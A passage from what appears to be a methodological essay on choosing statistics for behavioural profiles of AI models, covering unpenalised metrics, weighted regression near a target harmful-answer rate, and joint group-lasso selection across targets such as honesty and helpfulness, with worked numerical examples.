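The penalty doesn't include γ, the coefficients on the chosen metrics Z, so it can't set them to zero. The solution for β, the coefficients on the candidate statistics, is the same as if the evaluator had first regressed the target and every candidate on Z and then run an elastic net on the residuals. The elastic net therefore selects only statistics that help predict the target beyond what the chosen metrics already predict.

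Exempting metrics from the penalty uses up data quickly. With 13 reference models, an intercept and the twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues, all unpenalised, would fit the target perfectly and leave nothing for the other candidates to explain. It is more realistic to exempt two or three metrics, or to reduce the penalty on a larger number. Exemption also doesn't help with a metric that is zero in every reference model. Its column is constant, so the data don't determine its coefficient, and the evaluator has to report the metric separately. None of the AI studies discussed here has tried this compromise.

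### Weighting the cases

Carrella and colleagues suggest a different remedy for the housing model, which is to give more weight to simulation runs whose house prices are close to the real ones. The regression then minimises

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + the usual penalty.

They don't specify the weights, but one natural choice is

wᵢ = exp(−(sᵢ − s*)² / (2h²)),

where sᵢ is the price in run i, s* the real price, and h sets how quickly the weight falls. With a real price of $300,000 and h = $20,000, a run with a price of $310,000 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with $360,000 gets 0.01. The equation is then most accurate where the simulator produces realistic prices. Carrella and colleagues expect this to force the important component into the fit. That isn't guaranteed, because prices vary little among the runs with large weights, so the lasso may still drop the price itself. They also recommend comparing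 the weighted and unweighted fits.

For AI models, s could be the rate of harmful answers, with s* the new model's rate. The problem is again too few rows. Suppose 14 reference models have rates of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 13 percent, and the new model's rate is 2 percent. With h = 2 points, the weighted sample has an effective size of only about six models, by the usual formula (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². A simulator can produce more runs near s*, but an evaluator can't get more models there on demand. None of the AI studies discussed here uses this compromise either.

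### Selecting for several targets at once

A profile should keep separate traits apart, but selection for a single average score can remove exactly the statistics that distinguish them. Carrella and colleagues mention multi-task learning, which fits several targets together, as a way to capture dependencies between parameters. One standard form, the group lasso, minimises

Σₖ ‖yₖ − Xβₖ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(Σₖ βⱼₖ²),

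where k runs over the targets and j over the candidates. The square root ties together all the coefficients of one candidate, so the regression either keeps it for every target or drops it for all of them. If the candidates are standardised and uncorrelated, it keeps candidate j when √(Σₖ zⱼₖ²) exceeds λ/2, where zⱼₖ is the least-squares coefficient for target k.

The table compares three approaches for two targets, such as honesty and willingness to help. All of them use a threshold of 0.5.

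| Candidate | z, honesty | z, helpfulness | Lasso on the average | Separate lassos | Joint selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 | dropped (0.00) | kept for both | kept (0.85) |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | dropped (0.40) | dropped | kept (0.57) |
| C | 0.45 | 0.1 | dropped (0.28) | dropped | dropped (0.46) |

Candidate A is the best evidence of a trade-off between the two traits, but averaging the targets hides this evidence completely. Candidate B is moderately useful for both traits, but only joint selection shows this.

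Evaluators have tried parts of this on AI models. The explained-variance method that Smola tested selects jointly for many targets, but it selects without a penalty and the targets are mostly capability scores. PACE selected separately for each of its four targets. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models' behaviour in games such as the prisoners' dilemma and the ultimatum game. It removed unstable and redundant items separately for each of seven types of task, keeping 10 to 12 items per type, and produced a profile of seven scores instead of one. None of these studies applied a joint penalty to several behavioural targets.

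Selecting statistics for several targets together doesn't add reference models. If two targets correlate strongly across the same 13 models, an item that matches one by chance will tend to match the other too, so the second target provides little independent evidence. A serious behaviour that no reference model has shown can't be a target, because all its values are zero and any set of statistics would predict them perfectly.
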